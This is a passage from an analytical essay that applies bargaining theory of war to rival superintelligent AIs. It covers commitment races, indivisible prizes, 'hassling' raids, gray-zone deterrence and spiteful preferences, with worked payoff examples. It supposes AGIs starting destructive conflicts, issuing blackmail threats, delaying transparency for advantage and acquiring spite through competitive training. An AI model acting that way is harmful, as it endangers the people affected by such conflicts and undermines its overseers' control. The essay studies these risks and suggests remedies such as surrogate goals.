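Clifton expects the danger to be greatest early on, when AGIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design more transparent successors. Even an AGI that could make itself transparent might delay doing so if the work would let a rival get ahead.

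### Racing to commit first

Even perfectly transparent rivals have to choose among many possible deals. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is then better for both than war, but A wants 60 and B wants A to have 40. Each can gain by committing to a hard demand first, which leaves the other to accept a poor deal or fight.

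Suppose each rival can either insist on at least 58 or remain flexible. If one insists and the other is flexible, the first gets 58 and the second gets 42. If both are flexible, they get 50 each. If both insist, no deal is possible, and they fight a war worth 40 to each.

Let *q* be the chance that B insists. A expects 58(1 − *q*) + 40*q* from insisting and 50(1 − *q*) + 42*q* from being flexible. Insisting is better for A when *q* is below 80 per cent. If each thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to insist, both insist and they fight.

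How willing they are to take this gamble depends on the kind of war that follows. If two hard demands led to an all-out war worth −100 to each, insisting would be better only if *q* was below about 5 per cent. Secure deterrence that keeps the fighting limited therefore makes reckless commitments much more attractive. Of the reasons superintelligences might fail to settle, this one fits Snyder's paradox most closely, and greater intelligence doesn't obviously remove it.

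Better verification doesn't remove the risk of conflict either. Clifton points out that agents must sometimes commit before they know what others have committed to. Being better at making commitments could even cause more conflict, because it would encourage agents to make threats they then had to carry out.

Clifton mentions some partial remedies. Rivals could add a fallback to every commitment, so that if their demands were incompatible, they would try a second bargaining procedure, and then a third. Designers could also give an AI a "surrogate goal", so that it would respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as running simulations of clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its overseers really value. If a blackmailer carried out the harmless threat, nobody would be hurt. Both remedies work only if the rivals adopt them before making commitments they can't withdraw.

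### Prizes that can't be shared

Fearon finds indivisible goods the least convincing of his three explanations for war. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and nobody proposed alternating between two kings. But states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post about states, reaches the same view and treats commitment problems as the greater danger.

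Superintelligences might dispute something that only one of them can own, such as control over a unique site. A lottery at even odds would be worth 50 to each, compared with 40 for a war. But if A wins the lottery, B gets nothing and would do better to fight, which is still worth 40 to B. So the lottery works only if both have bound themselves to accept the result. Rivals that could solve the commitment problem would also be able to settle disputes of this kind.

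### Raids that take the place of a deal

When rivals can't trust each other to keep a settlement, limited conflict may be the next best option. Such a commitment problem also kept the players in Schram's model of accidental escalation from settling. Schram's earlier paper on rising states, *Hassling* (2021), shows that low-level force can prevent a larger war. A state "hassles" a rising rival by using limited force to weaken it, so that the rival's growth no longer gives the state a reason for a preventive war.

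In 2007, for example, Israel discovered that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor. It disabled Syrian air defences with a cyberattack and bombed the reactor. Schram also applies the idea to American operations against Iraq between 1991 and 2003 and to Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014.

An example shows why both sides may prefer raids to war. A and B dispute a prize worth 100. They currently have even odds of winning a war, which would cost each of them 10. If A keeps growing, its chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent, and any later settlement will divide the prize according to the odds. B can instead carry out raids that cost each side 3 and hold A's chance at 55 per cent. War now would leave each side with 40 on average, while raids followed by a settlement would leave A with 52 and B with 42.

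| Course of events | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A grows unhindered | 80 | 20 |
| B starts a preventive war | 40 | 40 |
| B hassles A | 52 | 42 |
| A promises to take only 55 and keeps its promise | 55 | 45 |

B won't let A grow unhindered, because even war would be better for B. Hassling A with raids is better than war for both sides. A promise by A to stop growing would be better still, but B can't rely on it. The raids are wasteful, yet neither side is irrational, and premise 5 holds in the relevant sense, because there is no settlement that B can trust. If A could stop growing by itself in a way B could see, the two would keep the 6 that the raids waste. A state with a reactor could do this more easily than a superintelligence whose growth came from secret research.

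Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, offers a different reason for such conflicts to persist. If they would continue even after a larger war, the winner of that war would gain less, so the declining state has less reason to start one. Both sides might like to stop the fighting for good, but stopping could lead the declining state to start a preventive war.

Hassling does less good between rivals that already deter each other. If the only larger war open to B is an all-out one worth −100, B won't start it even if it can't hassle. B still prefers hassling, which is worth 42, to letting A grow, which leaves B with 20. The hassling then prevents nothing worse and only adds a loss. It would replace an all-out war only if A's growth threatened B's means of retaliation.

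Being good at hassling can also backfire. In Schram (2020), *When Deterrence Fails*, the rising state doesn't know exactly how well its rival can hassle. The rising state may hold back if making its weapons programme 10 per cent larger raises the likelihood of war by 10 per cent. But it may go ahead if the rival becomes so good at precise strikes that a programme 90 per cent larger adds only the same risk. Schram suggests that this happened with Iraq. The United States bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days in 1998, and Saddam Hussein may have expected similar strikes, rather than the invasion that came in 2003, when he kept turning inspectors away.

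A state can also lose by becoming predictable. As long as A isn't sure whether B will respond to its growth with raids or war, A has a reason to be cautious. Once A knows that B will only raid, A can grow as much as the raids allow. Schram connects this with the proxy wars of the Cold War and the stability–instability paradox. Two superintelligences that understood each other well, and knew that neither would start an all-out war, would be very predictable to each other.

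Limited conflict may also build trust. In Schram and Yoder's model in *Putting Yourself Out There*, a state doesn't know the intentions of a rising rival. Because the state can respond with limited force, and not just do nothing or go to war, the rival can show that it is friendly by holding back. If this worked between superintelligences, hassling would become less frequent as each learned what the other wanted.

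### Why capable rivals pull their punches

*The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024), a study of states, argues that conflict in the "gray zone" between peace and war can be a success of deterrence, because a challenger may limit its aggression when it faces a credible threat of escalation. Officials often treat such conflict as a failure of deterrence. An earlier article about states, *Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022), describes them as "pulling-their-punches" in these conflicts. Its examples include Russia's unmarked soldiers in Ukraine and militias backed by Iran.

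A challenger may also use little force simply because that is efficient. Suppose A would gain 4 and lose 1 from a small operation, and gain 10 and lose 5 from a large one. Without any threat from B, A would prefer the large operation, which leaves it with 5 instead of 3. If A chooses the small one because it fears escalation, B's threat has deterred it. But if A would lose 8 from the large operation, it would choose the small one even without B's threat. An observer who saw only the small operation could not tell these cases apart.

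Either way, A is better off by 3. If B loses more than that, B could still make a deal to pay A to stop. Gannon and colleagues use the threat of escalation to explain why a strong challenger keeps its fighting small, but that threat does not explain why it fights instead of settling. Explaining that still requires one of the obstacles to bargaining, such as B's suspicion that A would take the money and then attack again.

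### Rivals that don't mind the losses

Fearon's argument assumes that both sides see fighting itself as a loss. He makes exceptions for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake and for leaders who behave like compulsive gamblers, as Hitler may have done. Superintelligences could have stranger preferences than any government.

A spiteful rival gains something from the other's losses. If A and B each subtract half of the other's payoff from their own, the range of acceptable deals in the original example shrinks from 40–60 to about 47–53. If each cares as much about harming the other as about helping itself, only an even split remains, and any disagreement about the odds could eliminate that too. Clifton also considers an unforgiving agent, one that would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept less than its preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences would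 fight as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither had chosen to make them.

Clifton thinks agents with no dislike of conflict at all are unlikely. Milder forms of spite are more plausible and would make every other obstacle to a settlement worse. Near-perfect deterrence might not restrain a mildly spiteful superintelligence much, because it could enjoy raids and still want to survive.

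Developers could create such preferences by accident. If they kept whichever AI did best relative to its opponents in training, they would reward AIs for hurting opponents even when this also hurt the AIs themselves. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its rival lose 3 gains 2 points relative to that rival. Clifton recommends finding and removing training environments of this kind if doing so doesn't make the resulting systems less competitive. A developer in a close race might not accept that this condition is met.
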